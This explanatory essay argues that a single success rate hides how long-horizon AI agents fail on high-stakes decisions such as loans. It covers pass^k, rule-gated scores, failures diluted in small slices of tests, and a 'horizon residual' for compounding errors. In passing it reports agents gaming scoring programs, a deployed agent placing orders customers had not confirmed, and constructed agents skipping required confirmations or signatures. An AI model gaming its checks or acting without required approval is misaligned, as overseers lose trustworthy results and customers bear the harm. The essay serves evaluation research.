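# Why a single success rate hides how long-horizon AI agents fail in high-stakes decisions

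## Long-horizon agents, high-stakes decisions and the success rate

An AI agent is a software system in which a large language model pursues a goal by taking actions, such as opening a file or querying a database, and reading the result of each action before choosing the next. A long-horizon agent does this over many dependent steps, so the result depends on keeping track of what happened earlier. The usual measure of such an agent is its success rate, the share of its attempts that end in the correct result. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe the mean success rate as the dominant approach to evaluating agents and grant that it gives developers a clean target.

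The models behind these agents are changing fast. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report from the nonprofit evaluator METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models are rapidly getting better at work relevant to AI research and development, and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure.

A task can be long in hours, actions or text, but no particular number of steps makes it long-horizon. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) use the term when the outcome depends on the agent retaining earlier information, respecting the links between steps or recovering from problems. One run they analyse shows why they avoid a step count. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody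 else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. The run contained 98 actions over 22 minutes, but the outcome was decided by renaming the account and misdirecting the message, the only two actions that changed anything outside the agent.

### Inside a run

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, such as processing a loan application. The harness, which is the software around the model, assembles a prompt containing the instructions, a list of tools the model may use, and a record of what has happened so far. The model reads the prompt, reasons about what to do, and produces either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to open the applicant's pay statement. The harness carries out the request and appends the result to the prompt. The model then reads the longer prompt, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling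 the Codex agent loop*, describes these steps for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it hands control back to the user.

In this simple design, updating memory just means adding to the prompt. The prompt can't grow forever, because every model has a context window, a maximum amount of text it can take into account at once, including its own output. The window is measured in tokens, the word-pieces in which a model handles text. Codex deals with this limit through compaction. Once the token count passes a threshold, the harness replaces the conversation with a shorter version. In an early implementation, the user typed a command and the model wrote a summary, which became the new starting point. Codex now compacts automatically. Either way, the agent continues from the replacement and no longer has in its prompt any exact figure that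 the replacement leaves out.

Other harnesses also store notes outside the prompt and fetch them when needed, which is one reason to distinguish long-term memory from context length and horizon. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, treats the horizon as a property of the task, context length as a property of the model, and long-term memory as a property of the whole system. These can vary independently. A model with a short context window can complete a very long task if the harness summarizes often enough, though summarizing puts correctness at some risk. If each session starts with an empty context, even a model with a very large window retains nothing from earlier sessions.

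The survey also reports that the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness. A test score therefore measures the model and the harness together, a point also made in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. If an agent loses track of a customer's income halfway through a file, the cause may be how the harness compacts text, and a more capable model might not fix it.

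The full record of a run is its trajectory: the agent's reasoning, its actions and what came back from them. Wang, Wen and colleagues write it as an alternating sequence

x₀, a₀, o₁, x₁, a₁, o₂, …, x_T

where x is the state of the agent and its surroundings, a an action and o the observation that follows it. The last term, x_T, is the state in which the run ends. Most of what follows about scoring comes down to how much of this sequence a test examines.

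### From a run to a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for deciding whether a run passed. For agents, the rule usually checks the final state, x_T. Anthropic uses a flight booking to distinguish the transcript from the outcome. The agent may end by telling the customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

A widely used benchmark of this kind, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has a policy document and a set of database tools. Each task is designed so that the policy and the customer's wishes allow only one final state of the database. In one task, a customer returns a water bottle and wants to know how much money two different options would save. When the conversation ends, a program compares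 the database with the expected one, in which the return is the only change, and searches the agent's messages for the amounts 54.04 and 41.64. Each check scores 0 or 1, and the two scores are multiplied, so the run passes only if both checks succeed.

This design keeps grading quick and objective whatever course the conversation takes, but it can miss policy violations along the way. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could pass even if it issued the return without first asking the customer to confirm, which the shop's policy forbids. In the notation above, the check is a condition on x_T alone, whereas obeying the policy is a condition on every action a₀, a₁ and so on. Some benchmarks examine the final state more broadly. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) includes one of these in a comparison: AppWorld, a set of 750 tasks on simulated phone and web apps. Its tests look for unintended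 changes as well as the intended one, so they would catch a stray deletion but not a missing confirmation, because asking for confirmation doesn't change the data.

Comparing databases also cannot show whether a letter explains a refusal properly, or at which step a run went wrong. For such questions evaluators often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output or trajectory against written criteria. Anthropic recommends these judges for open-ended work but warns that their verdicts vary when the same output is graded again and need calibration against human graders. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) used an LLM judge to assign causes to failed runs, after comparing its labels with those of experts on 40 trajectories. They needed the whole trajectory because a failure can begin at any stage of the agent's loop (observing, planning,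 acting or remembering) and then compound over later passes.

The success rate is calculated the same way however each attempt is graded. If an agent passes c of its n attempts at a task, its success rate on that task is c/n, and the benchmark's success rate is the average over all tasks.

Because a model's output varies between attempts, a customer may care less about the average than about whether the agent gets the same request right every time. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k to measure the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k separate attempts at the same task. They estimate it by dividing the number of ways to pick k runs from the c successful ones by the number of ways to pick k runs from all n. If an agent succeeds in four of five runs, its success rate is 80%. There are six ways to pick two of the four successful runs and ten ways to pick two of all five, so pass^2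 is 6/10, or 60%. Pass^3 is 4/10, or 40%. As with the success rate, the benchmark reports the average over its tasks.

An older measure with a similar name, pass@k, is the probability of *at least one* success in k attempts. It suits a programmer who can try several solutions and keep the one that works. The two measures are equal at k = 1, and the gap between them grows with k. In Anthropic's example, an agent that passes 75% of the time has a pass^3 of 0.75³, or about 42%. Its pass@3 would be about 98%. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) treats pass@k as an upper bound on success under repeated sampling and pass^k as a lower bound on consistent performance.

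Raising the single-attempt success rate to the power k gives pass^k, the chance that an agent passes a task in all k attempts, only if every task is equally hard for the agent. In the 2024 τ-bench experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4o passed about 61% of the shop tasks at a single attempt and scored about 25% on pass^8. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been near 2%. The agent must therefore have solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely, and a reader given only one of the two figures could not tell this. GPT-4o is long out of date, but the arithmetic holds for any agent. Pass^k also has a further limit for any agent, because it applies the same check to every run, and a fault that the check cannot detect in one run will also go undetected in eight.

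### What makes a decision high-stakes

How much an undetected fault matters depends on what the agent is deciding. Srinivasan (2026), in *Four-Axis Decision Alignment for Long-Horizon Enterprise AI Agents*, takes loan underwriting, insurance claims and medical authorization as typical high-stakes cases. In these cases, the decision binds a person or firm, and the reasons for it have to satisfy an outside regulator, auditor or court. The file is also long. For a mortgage, the agent may have to work through tax returns, bank statements, a credit report, a property appraisal and several rounds of letters, which together can exceed its context window.

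Such decisions may also be hard to reverse. Software can restore an agent to an earlier saved state, but Wang, Wen and colleagues point out that this does not undo its effects on outside systems. For example, a payment may already have gone out, or a family may have lost the house it meant to buy. It therefore matters a great deal whether a person reviews the agent's work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues argue that a 90% success rate can be good enough for an assistant whose work somebody checks, but not for an agent acting on its own, if nobody can predict which tasks it will get wrong.

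Lenders are already moving this kind of work to AI. *First Internet Bank Bets AI Means More Loans, Not Fewer People* (2026), from the trade news site PYMNTS, reports that an Indiana bank uses agents to review small-business loan applications for compliance. A review that used to take eight to ten hours now takes less than one, but that doesn't mean the reviews are correct. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) reports that other banks let AI score borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules. *The Housing Market Hands More Decisions to AI* (2026), also from PYMNTS, describes mortgage lenders using agents to shorten applications and handle routine servicing.

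### One loan application, four runs

In a constructed example, a loan applicant earns $142,000 a year, or $11,833 a month, and owes $6,200 a month in debt payments. The applicant meets the lender's minimum income, but the lender refuses any loan when debt payments exceed 43% of income, and this applicant's payments are 52.4%. Refusal is correct, so the benchmark's pass-or-fail check passes any run that ends in "refuse" and fails any other.

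In run 1, the agent loses the exact income figure. It reads the figure early on, but many documents later the harness compacts the context, and the summary records only that income is "above the minimum". When the agent decides, it has the debts but not the income, so it can't calculate the debt-to-income ratio. It treats the income requirement as met and approves the loan. Srinivasan uses the same $142,000 and a nearly identical summary to illustrate how a rule can't be applied when a vague description replaces the number it needs.

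In **run 2**, both figures are in the context when the agent decides, but it mistakenly divides the monthly debt (6,200) by the yearly income (142,000) and gets 4.4%. Because that is far below 43%, the agent approves.

In run 3, the agent calculates a ratio of 52.4% and refuses the application. In its letter to the applicant, it gives the vague reason "credit factors" and mentions neither the ratio nor the limit. US lending law requires specific and accurate reasons, and the applicant cannot tell from this letter whether to pay down debt, correct an error in the file or apply elsewhere.

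In run 4, the income document is missing from the file. The agent should ask for it or pass the case to a person, because it can't calculate the ratio without an income. It refuses anyway. The missing document would have shown an income of $142,000, so the refusal matches the answer key only by luck.

| Run | Income available at the decision | Ratio the agent used | Decision | Result of the check |
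|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "above the minimum" | none | approve | fail |
| 2 | $142,000 | 4.4% | approve | fail |
| 3 | $142,000 | 52.4% | refuse | pass |
| 4 | missing | none | refuse | pass |

The success rate is 50%, although all four runs were flawed. The number also does not help a developer improve the agent. Keeping exact figures through compaction would fix run 1 but not run 2, where the agent had the figures and misused them. Fixing either run alone would raise the success rate to the same 75%. A proper letter in run 3 would not change it. If the agent in run 4 had correctly referred the case to a person, the check would have found no refusal and recorded a failure, lowering the success rate to 25%.

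## What one average shows and what it leaves out

The main argument for the success rate is that it counts correct decisions, which are what a bank wants when it hands its loan files to an agent. Even critics accept this argument. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Layer-Isolated Evaluation*, object to guiding development by a single total but still call outcome success "the metric that matters to a user".

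Checking the final state also takes little effort, because nobody has to decide whether the agent reasoned well, which two experts may disagree about. And a single number makes it easier to choose which of two versions of an agent to ship, whereas a list of five failure rates may favor one version on three rates and the other on two.

### Comparing models over time

A single scale is most useful when the tests keep changing. Once the best models pass nearly every task in a benchmark, it no longer separates them. A harder benchmark replaces it, and nobody can compare the new scores directly with the old ones. The research group Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index to solve this problem. Epoch AI combines results from 41 benchmarks, estimates how hard each one is using models tested on several of them, and gives a model a higher score for doing well on the harder ones. *A Rosetta Stone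 for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the statistical method, which puts model ability and benchmark difficulty on the same numerical scale.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index in November 2026, beating the previous high of 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A recent change of method also lets the group estimate how likely one model is to be more capable than another, which readers could not get as directly from 41 separate scores. The group gives Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

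The time horizon is another single figure, which expresses an agent's ability as a length of task. METR describes the calculation in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. The horizons of leading models have doubled at regular intervals, and METR has seen no sign of the growth slowing. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

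The trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than the exact figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. Equal multiples of human time also aren't equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

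An agent with a two-hour horizon can have very different chances of success on different two-hour tasks, rather than a 50% chance on each. METR looked at how an agent running GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. It would have been useless to someone whose work resembled the tasks it always failed.

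METR's practice also shows that automatic scoring can require a lot of human work. Agents sometimes pass by gaming the scoring program, so METR searches the runs for signs of this, and several people review the suspicious ones and correct the scores where necessary. The whole evaluation typically takes at least a week or two.

### A general ability behind the scores

Putting every model on one scale makes sense only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and they generally do. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks rank the models identically. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones. Epoch AI cites this agreement as its reason for publishing a single index.

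Factor analysis is a statistical method that looks for a few underlying quantities, called factors, that could produce the correlations among many scores. Psychologists have long found a strong general factor in human test scores, and researchers keep finding something similar in language models. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance on 12 tests. The leading factor accounted for almost 70% in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) and 90% in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), though the 90% figure comes from only 19 models on five benchmarks. How many further factors to count is less settled. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three factors, for comprehension, language modeling and reasoning.

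*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) included tests that resemble agents' paid work, among them a banking benchmark from the same family as τ-bench. For the 96 model configurations with complete scores, one component accounted for 79.4% of the variance across 12 benchmarks, and the work benchmarks did not form a separate factor. How well a model does overall is therefore a good first guide to how well it will do in a simulated bank.

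A single average is an incomplete guide. Model release date accounts for about half of the variation in Zhu's leading factor, so part of this general ability just reflects newer models being better at nearly everything. Zhu also withheld one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the rest. Three factors gave slightly better predictions than one, but one did better under a different family of prediction methods.

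The evidence is also mostly about capability, and safety benchmarks agree with one another less. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. Rankings on knowledge and reasoning tests agreed about as well across the two subjects as within them, but safety benchmarks that supposedly measured the same thing often agreed only weakly. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), a single factor explained 47% of the variance on eight safety benchmarks and fitted the data poorly. Three factors fitted much better, including one that reflected how strictly a model refuses requests and another, almost unrelated to it, that reflected truthfulness. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a median correlation of only 0.22 among safety benchmarks for agents and inferred that they share no common factor. Obeying a lender's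 rules differs from refusing a dangerous request, but these results give reason to doubt that a high capability score guarantees either.

A single score can still rank models, but the ranking doesn't show whether the top model is good enough. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group's work. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index.

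Factor analysis cannot recover the causes of failure either. It starts from right-or-wrong results, usually summed into one score per benchmark, which don't record why a run failed. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, confirmed a general factor across 156 models and 10 benchmarks, and then found that models failed the same task in different ways. In one game, a model had to find tokens hidden in boxes without reopening boxes it had already ruled out. When the boxes appeared as pictures, stronger models tended to err by losing track of what they had opened. Weaker models more often misread the display or the instructions, for example by naming a box that did not exist.

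### Equal scores, different failures

Suppose two agents, A and B, each decide 100 insurance claims and get 80 right. Agent A fails 18 times because it loses a fact from earlier in the file, and twice because it breaks a rule in a way that changes the result. Agent B fails twice for the first reason and 18 times for the second. Any ranking based on their 80% success rate would put them level.

Each developer now gives its agent a memory that never loses a fact. Agent A rises to 98 correct claims and agent B to 82. B's developer did the same work as A's for a gain of 2 points instead of 18, and could not have predicted this from the 80% success rate. The example assumes that each failure has one cause and that removing that cause corrects the claim. In a real run, recovering a lost income figure might only expose a bad calculation later on, so 98 is the upper limit for agent A.

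Real evaluations pool failures in the same way. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, reviewed 27 papers covering 19 benchmarks and found that gains in reported scores often hid recurring kinds of failure. These include malformed tool calls, plans that ignore a constraint, and performance that worsens as context accumulates, though longer tasks may simply be harder. They also found that adding software around the model did not consistently make agents more reliable. One possible reason is that developers add it without knowing which kind of failure they need to fix.

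### Rules broken on the way to a correct result

Agent B's 18 rule failures lowered its score, but other violations, like the unconfirmed return in τ-bench, do not affect the score. Suppose B also broke a rule in 24 of its 80 successes, say by paying valid claims without the second signature the insurer requires. Those 24 runs are corrupt successes. The gated success rate counts only runs that reach the correct result and follow every required rule. B has 56 such runs, so its gated rate is 56%. If A broke no rules in its successful runs, its gated rate is still 80%.

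| Out of 100 claims | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct results | 80 | 80 |
| Failures from a lost fact | 18 | 2 |
| Failures from a broken rule | 2 | 18 |
| Correct results after a perfect memory fix | 98 | 82 |
| Correct results that broke a rule | 0 | 24 |
| Correct results with every rule obeyed | 80 | 56 |

B broke a rule in 42 of its 100 claims, but only 18 of those lowered its success rate. Making B obey every rule would raise its success rate by 18 points and its gated rate by 42, from 56% to 98%. Someone watching only the success rate would see less than half of the benefit and might decide that the fix wasn't worth making.

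The 24 is an invented figure; the discussion of rule violations below gives measured rates for real agents. METR reports a related effect in software work, where agents score substantially lower when METR evaluates their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

### A collapse in a small group of cases

An average can also hide a severe failure because few of the tests involve it. Call a group of tests of one kind a slice. If a slice makes up a share *w* of all the tests, and its pass rate falls by *d* while everything else stays the same, the total falls by

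*w* × *d*

If the pass rate falls by 60 points in a slice containing 5% of the tests, that lowers the overall pass rate by 0.05 × 60, or 3 points.

Suppose a test set has 300 loan applications, 15 of them from self-employed people whose income the agent has to work out from several tax returns. After a change to the harness, compaction starts dropping one of the returns, and the agent goes from deciding 14 of the 15 correctly to deciding only 5 correctly. Its overall result falls from 270 correct decisions to 261, or from 90% to 87%, which still looks respectable even though the agent now gets two-thirds of the self-employed applications wrong.

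A fall of 3 points is also hard to distinguish from chance. The standard error of a pass rate *p* measured on *n* tests, a typical size for its random error, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a 90% pass rate on 300 tests, it is 1.7 points. The difference between two such measurements has a larger standard error, about 2.4 points, because both contribute error. If a developer tested an unchanged agent twice, each time on a fresh set of 300 cases, the two results would differ by 3 points or more over a fifth of the time. Reusing the same cases reduces the noise but doesn't remove it. On the 15 self-employed applicants alone, the pass rate falls from 93% to 33%, while the standard error at the starting rate is about 6 points.

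Checking results slice by slice raises the risk of false alarms. If a developer watches 20 independent slices, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one false alarm will occur in almost two evaluations out of three. A pass rate based on only three tests also means very little.

### Damaging one part of an agent at a time

In June 2026 Zhang and colleagues measured this kind of dilution in a deployed agent that their company, Lumivate, uses to take food and drink orders. They examined only this agent, and only the parts of it that run without a language model. Those parts match a customer's words to menu items, check prices and allergens, and apply fixed rules for escalating a request. They always give the same output for the same input, so a program can check them exactly.

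The team divided the agent's behavior into 23 slices and wrote 238 tests, all of which passed at the start. Most of the tests run in 2.4 seconds combined, while one live conversation with the agent takes a median of 73 seconds. The team then damaged one part at a time, for example by replacing the escalation rule with one that never escalates, and reran the tests.

| Damaged part | Tests in its slice | Fall in the slice (points) | Fall in the total (points) |
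|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for out-of-scope requests | 11 | 36.4 | 1.7 |
| Detection of the customer's intent | 20 | 25.0 | 4.2 |
| Escalation rule | 16 | 50.0 | 4.6 |
| Defensive scan of the input | 19 | 63.2 | 5.0 |
| Rewriting of the customer's wording | 15 | 80.0 | 5.9 |
| Splitting of a request into sub-goals | 11 | 90.9 | 5.9 |
| Matching of words to menu items | 21 | 95.2 | 26.5 |

For six of the seven faults, the total fell by only 1.7 to 5.9 points, while the slice for the damaged part fell by 25 to 91. The formula reproduces the results for the out-of-scope filter and the defensive scan. The filter's slice, for example, holds 11 of the 238 tests, and 11/238 × 36.4 is 1.7. Other faults lowered the total by more than their own slice accounts for because they also broke tests elsewhere. Damaging the detection of intent, for example, made five tests fail in its own slice and another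 five in the six-test slice for stored knowledge. Menu matching is the extreme case because much of the agent depends on it. Damaging it changed the results in nine slices and lowered the total by 26.5 points, a drop that would be obvious from the total alone.

As Zhang and colleagues point out, it is unsurprising that tests written for one part fail when that part breaks. The more informative result is that little else changed. The damaged part's slice had the largest fall in five of the seven cases and one of the three largest in all seven, so a developer would have known roughly where to look.

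Even a fall of 1.7 points in the total proved that something had broken, because every test had passed beforehand and no model was running that could make the results vary. They describe such small falls as easy to dismiss as run-to-run variation, but that becomes a real difficulty when a language model is part of the test and the starting rate is 90%, as in the loan example.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the seven faults on a second menu, from Starbucks in Singapore, with 16 new tests. The matching slices fell by 50 to 100 points. The totals fell by 6 to 38 points, more than on the first menu, because each slice was a much larger share of a small test set. How much a total hides a fault therefore depends on the mix of tests as well as on the fault.

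The company had also encountered a real failure of this kind. Its agent had occasionally placed orders that the customer had not confirmed, so the developers tightened the rule against this, but they made it too strict. In roughly half of the rounds in the affected period, the customer confirmed and the agent placed no order. An LLM judge's overall verdict on live conversations barely changed, and the company found the fault only through exhaustive human review.

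The slice scores would not have revealed it either, because the slice for that part of the agent contains no tests. The slice for the agent's memory is also empty. Zhang and colleagues mark such slices "uncovered" instead of counting them as perfect scores, so the gap is at least visible. When they put two old bugs from the agent's history back into the code, no slice's score changed, because no test covered the affected behavior.

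## Separating longer tasks from harder ones

Agents usually succeed less often on longer tasks, but a falling success rate doesn't show that they lose track of what they are doing. In *SWE-Chain* (2026), coding agents upgrade software packages through a series of releases, each time building on their own earlier changes, and reach an average resolving rate of 44.8%. They may fail because the upgrades are hard or because their earlier changes cause problems later, and the average doesn't separate the two.

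Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, distinguish three reasons an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. A longer task has more steps, so the agent has more chances to make a mistake even if no step is harder. The individual steps may also be harder, as when a thick loan file includes a foreign tax return and a thin one doesn't. Or the agent's earlier work may make its later work harder, because an early mistake is still in the file or a figure it needs has dropped out of its context.

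These causes tend to occur together in ordinary tasks, but a fix for one may not help with the other. Double-checking every step, for example, reduces ordinary slips but does little to help an agent that no longer has the applicant's income figure.

Counting steps doesn't separate longer tasks from harder ones. Peng and colleagues compare a hundred independent file renamings with a change to a database's structure that has to be carried through the storage code, the programming interface and the client software, in that order. The second task has only four stages, but a mistake in one can spoil all the later ones.

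### What compounding alone predicts

Suppose an agent completes each step with probability *p*, mistakes are independent of one another, and the agent never repairs one. The probability that it completes all *n* steps is

*p*ⁿ

An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. Its success rate falls below one half at 69 steps, or at 35 steps if it gets 98% of steps right. A small, constant error rate can therefore cause success to decline steeply as tasks get longer, even if the agent has no special weakness in long work.

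Real steps are not equally hard, so the general version measures each stage separately. A stage here is a part of the task with its own test, such as "the agent has extracted the correct income". The evaluator starts the agent from a checkpoint, a saved state in which all the earlier stages are already complete and correct, and records how often it passes the next one. If *q*ᵢ is the success rate at stage *i*, the expected success rate for the whole task is the product

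P_expected = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

If an agent's success rates on two stages tested separately are 90% and 80%, multiplying them gives a predicted success rate of 72% for the full run. The stage tests have to use the same model, harness and tools as the full run. The prediction accounts for both the number of stages and their difficulty, because harder stages have lower success rates. If the full run does worse than predicted, this suggests a problem that arises only when the agent works through the stages in one go.

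Stage success rates have to be multiplied within each task before averaging across tasks. Suppose half of the tasks have two stages that the agent always passes, and the other half have two stages that it passes 50% of the time. The average stage success rate is 75%, and squaring it gives 56%, but the correct prediction is the average of 100% and 25%, or 62.5%. The same effect kept GPT-4o's pass^8 on τ-bench far above its average success rate raised to the eighth power.

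### The horizon residual

Peng and colleagues summarize the comparison in one number, the horizon residual:

Γ = ln(P_expected / P_observed)

A residual of zero means the full runs did as well as predicted from the separate stages. A positive residual means they did worse, and a negative one means they did better.

Their example is a coding agent with four repairs to make. It succeeds at each repair 80% of the time when it starts from a checkpoint, so its expected success rate for all four is 0.8⁴, or 41%. An observed rate near 41% would need no further explanation. If the agent completes all four repairs in only 10% of full runs, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or 1.41, so it succeeds about a quarter as often as predicted.

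The residual also splits by stage. Let *r*ᵢ be the success rate at stage *i* in full runs, counting only the runs that passed every earlier stage. The observed success rate is the product of these rates, so the residual is a sum:

Γ = ln(*q*₁/*r*₁) + ln(*q*₂/*r*₂) + … + ln(*q*ₙ/*r*ₙ)

Peng and colleagues suppose that the four repairs contribute 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1. The formula then gives the success rates in full runs.

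| Repair | Success from a checkpoint | Success in a full run | Contribution to the residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 65% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 80% | 49% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 80% | 44% | 0.6 |
| 4 | 80% | 72% | 0.1 |

The table shows the shortfall at the third repair, where a developer would look first, but the problem may have begun earlier. In run 1 of the loan example, the harness dropped the exact income during compaction, and the damage appeared only when the agent had to calculate the debt-to-income ratio. The same agent might calculate the ratio correctly every time if it started from a checkpoint that supplied the income. The residual would then be large at the calculation stage, although nothing was wrong with the agent's arithmetic.

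To find the cause, the evaluator needs another experiment that changes only one thing, such as putting the exact income back into the context just before the calculation. If the shortfall disappears, the missing figure caused it.

The residual also depends on the choice of checkpoints. If a checkpoint provides the income and the debts and the agent only has to calculate the ratio, the agent doesn't have to work out which figures matter, as it would in a full run. In software, an agent may solve an early stage in a valid way that doesn't fit the official starting point for the next one. Peng and colleagues accept that two reasonable sets of checkpoints could give residuals of opposite sign. They recommend fixing several sets in advance and drawing a conclusion only if all of them give the same sign.

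The residual is unstable when success rates are low. With 100 trials of each repair and 100 full runs, the paper's approximate formula gives a standard error of about 0.3 for the residual of 1.41, so the true shortfall could plausibly be from twofold to nearly eightfold. If only one of the 100 full runs succeeded, the standard error would be about 1, and if none did, the residual would be infinite.

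The simple product also assumes that one failed stage makes the whole task fail, but real agents sometimes notice a mistake and go back. If two stages each have a success rate of 80%, the product predicts 64% success. An agent that later repairs half of its first-stage mistakes succeeds 72% of the time, so the residual is negative. Recoveries could therefore offset real damage and leave a residual near zero. Tasks with retries or several possible routes need a simulation of how the agent moves between states.

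*Benchmarking the Residual* is a position paper with no measurements of its own. Several of the studies it reviews include parts of the procedure, but none carries out all of it.

### Agents that build on their own changes

The closest comparison comes from bug fixing. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) collects 304 real bugs from 54 Python projects into 100 chains, in which the fixes touch overlapping code. Nearly all the chains contain three bugs. In one condition, the agent starts each bug with the official fixes for all the earlier bugs in place. In the other, it starts with its own earlier changes. Averaged over seven models and three ways of managing the context, agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started from the official fixes and 36.5% when they started from their own changes.

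The position of a bug in its chain helps to separate the causes. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the three-bug chains:

| Bug | Fixed from a corrected state | Fixed after the agent's own changes |
|---|---|---|
| First | 61.2% | 62.5% |
| Second | 70.4% | 40.5% |
| Third | 75.9% | 28.2% |

When GPT-5.5 started from a corrected state, it did better on later bugs than on earlier ones, so harder steps can't explain why it declined when it inherited its own changes. The two conditions give nearly the same result on the first bug, where there is nothing to inherit. The other six models show the same decline when they inherit their own changes.

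The decline came from problems the agent's earlier fixes left in the code, not from a crowded context, since the agent began each bug with a fresh conversation. When Jin and colleagues let it keep the conversation from earlier bugs, the average barely moved, from 36.5% to 36.9%. Where they could trace a later failure to a single file, the agent had usually changed too little, and such omissions outnumbered excessive edits by about nine to one. In a project called MONAI, the official fix for one bug covers five files, but the agent edited only the two that the bug report named. As a result, a later test failed even though the agent's next change was correct.

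Jin and colleagues also counted the later failures on bugs that the same model had fixed from a corrected state. With the full conversation text kept in context, these made up 318 of the 663 failures (48%), and they attribute all 318 to the agent's accumulated errors. That goes too far, because a model's results vary between attempts. An agent that fixes a bug two times in three will often pass one attempt and fail another, even with no earlier errors to affect it. The fall in the average rates is better evidence that accumulated errors cause failures.

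When only a fully repaired chain is useful, a bug-by-bug average can also exaggerate what a user loses. Agents fixed every bug in 20.0% of chains when each bug started from a corrected state, and in 17.0% when they inherited their own changes. The 20.0% is a rough P_expected because it counts the chains in which every separate attempt succeeded, so the residual is ln(20.0/17.0), or only 0.16. Most of the shortfall in completed chains therefore comes from ordinary compounding, since an agent that fixes about 60% of bugs will seldom fix three in a row.

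The two comparisons differ so much because inherited damage mainly affects chains that have already failed, since an agent that fixes the early bugs properly leaves itself workable code. An agent that gets the first bug wrong has already failed the chain, but its failures on the second and third bugs still lower the bug-by-bug average. In the inherited condition, agents fixed about 22% of third bugs and completed 17% of chains, so roughly three-quarters of their successes on the third bug came in chains with no earlier failure.

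That small residual is an average over 21 combinations of model and context management, and the results vary a good deal between them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 10 completed chains to 5 in one configuration, while GPT-5.5 rose from 23 to 25 in another. With only 100 chains, changes of this size may be due to chance. The chains are also short, and Jin and colleagues kept only those in which another model could fix more than half of the bugs from a corrected state. Some later tests check for details that no earlier bug report mentioned, so no agent could have prepared for them.

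*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a wider gap over longer stretches of work. It divided the history of seven open-source projects into 98 coherent pieces of development, called milestones, with 9 to 23 per project. When each milestone started from the project's official code, leading models scored over 80%. When agents built continuously on their own code, the best score was 38.03%, by Claude Opus 4.6. On scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped from 93.2% to 21.1%.

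These scores give partial credit, so they are not success rates. Each one combines recall, the share of required new tests that pass, with precision, which falls when the agent breaks something that used to work. In continuous work, no agent fully completed more than 13.37% of the milestones. Multiplying partial scores doesn't give a probability of success, so the gap between 80% and 38% can't be used to calculate a horizon residual.

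Splitting the score shows that agents kept adding working features at a nearly steady rate while the features they had broken piled up. Deng and colleagues conclude that the agents could still write new code but could not stop old code from breaking. A test of only the latest feature would have missed most of the decline.

### Whether longer tasks fail in different ways

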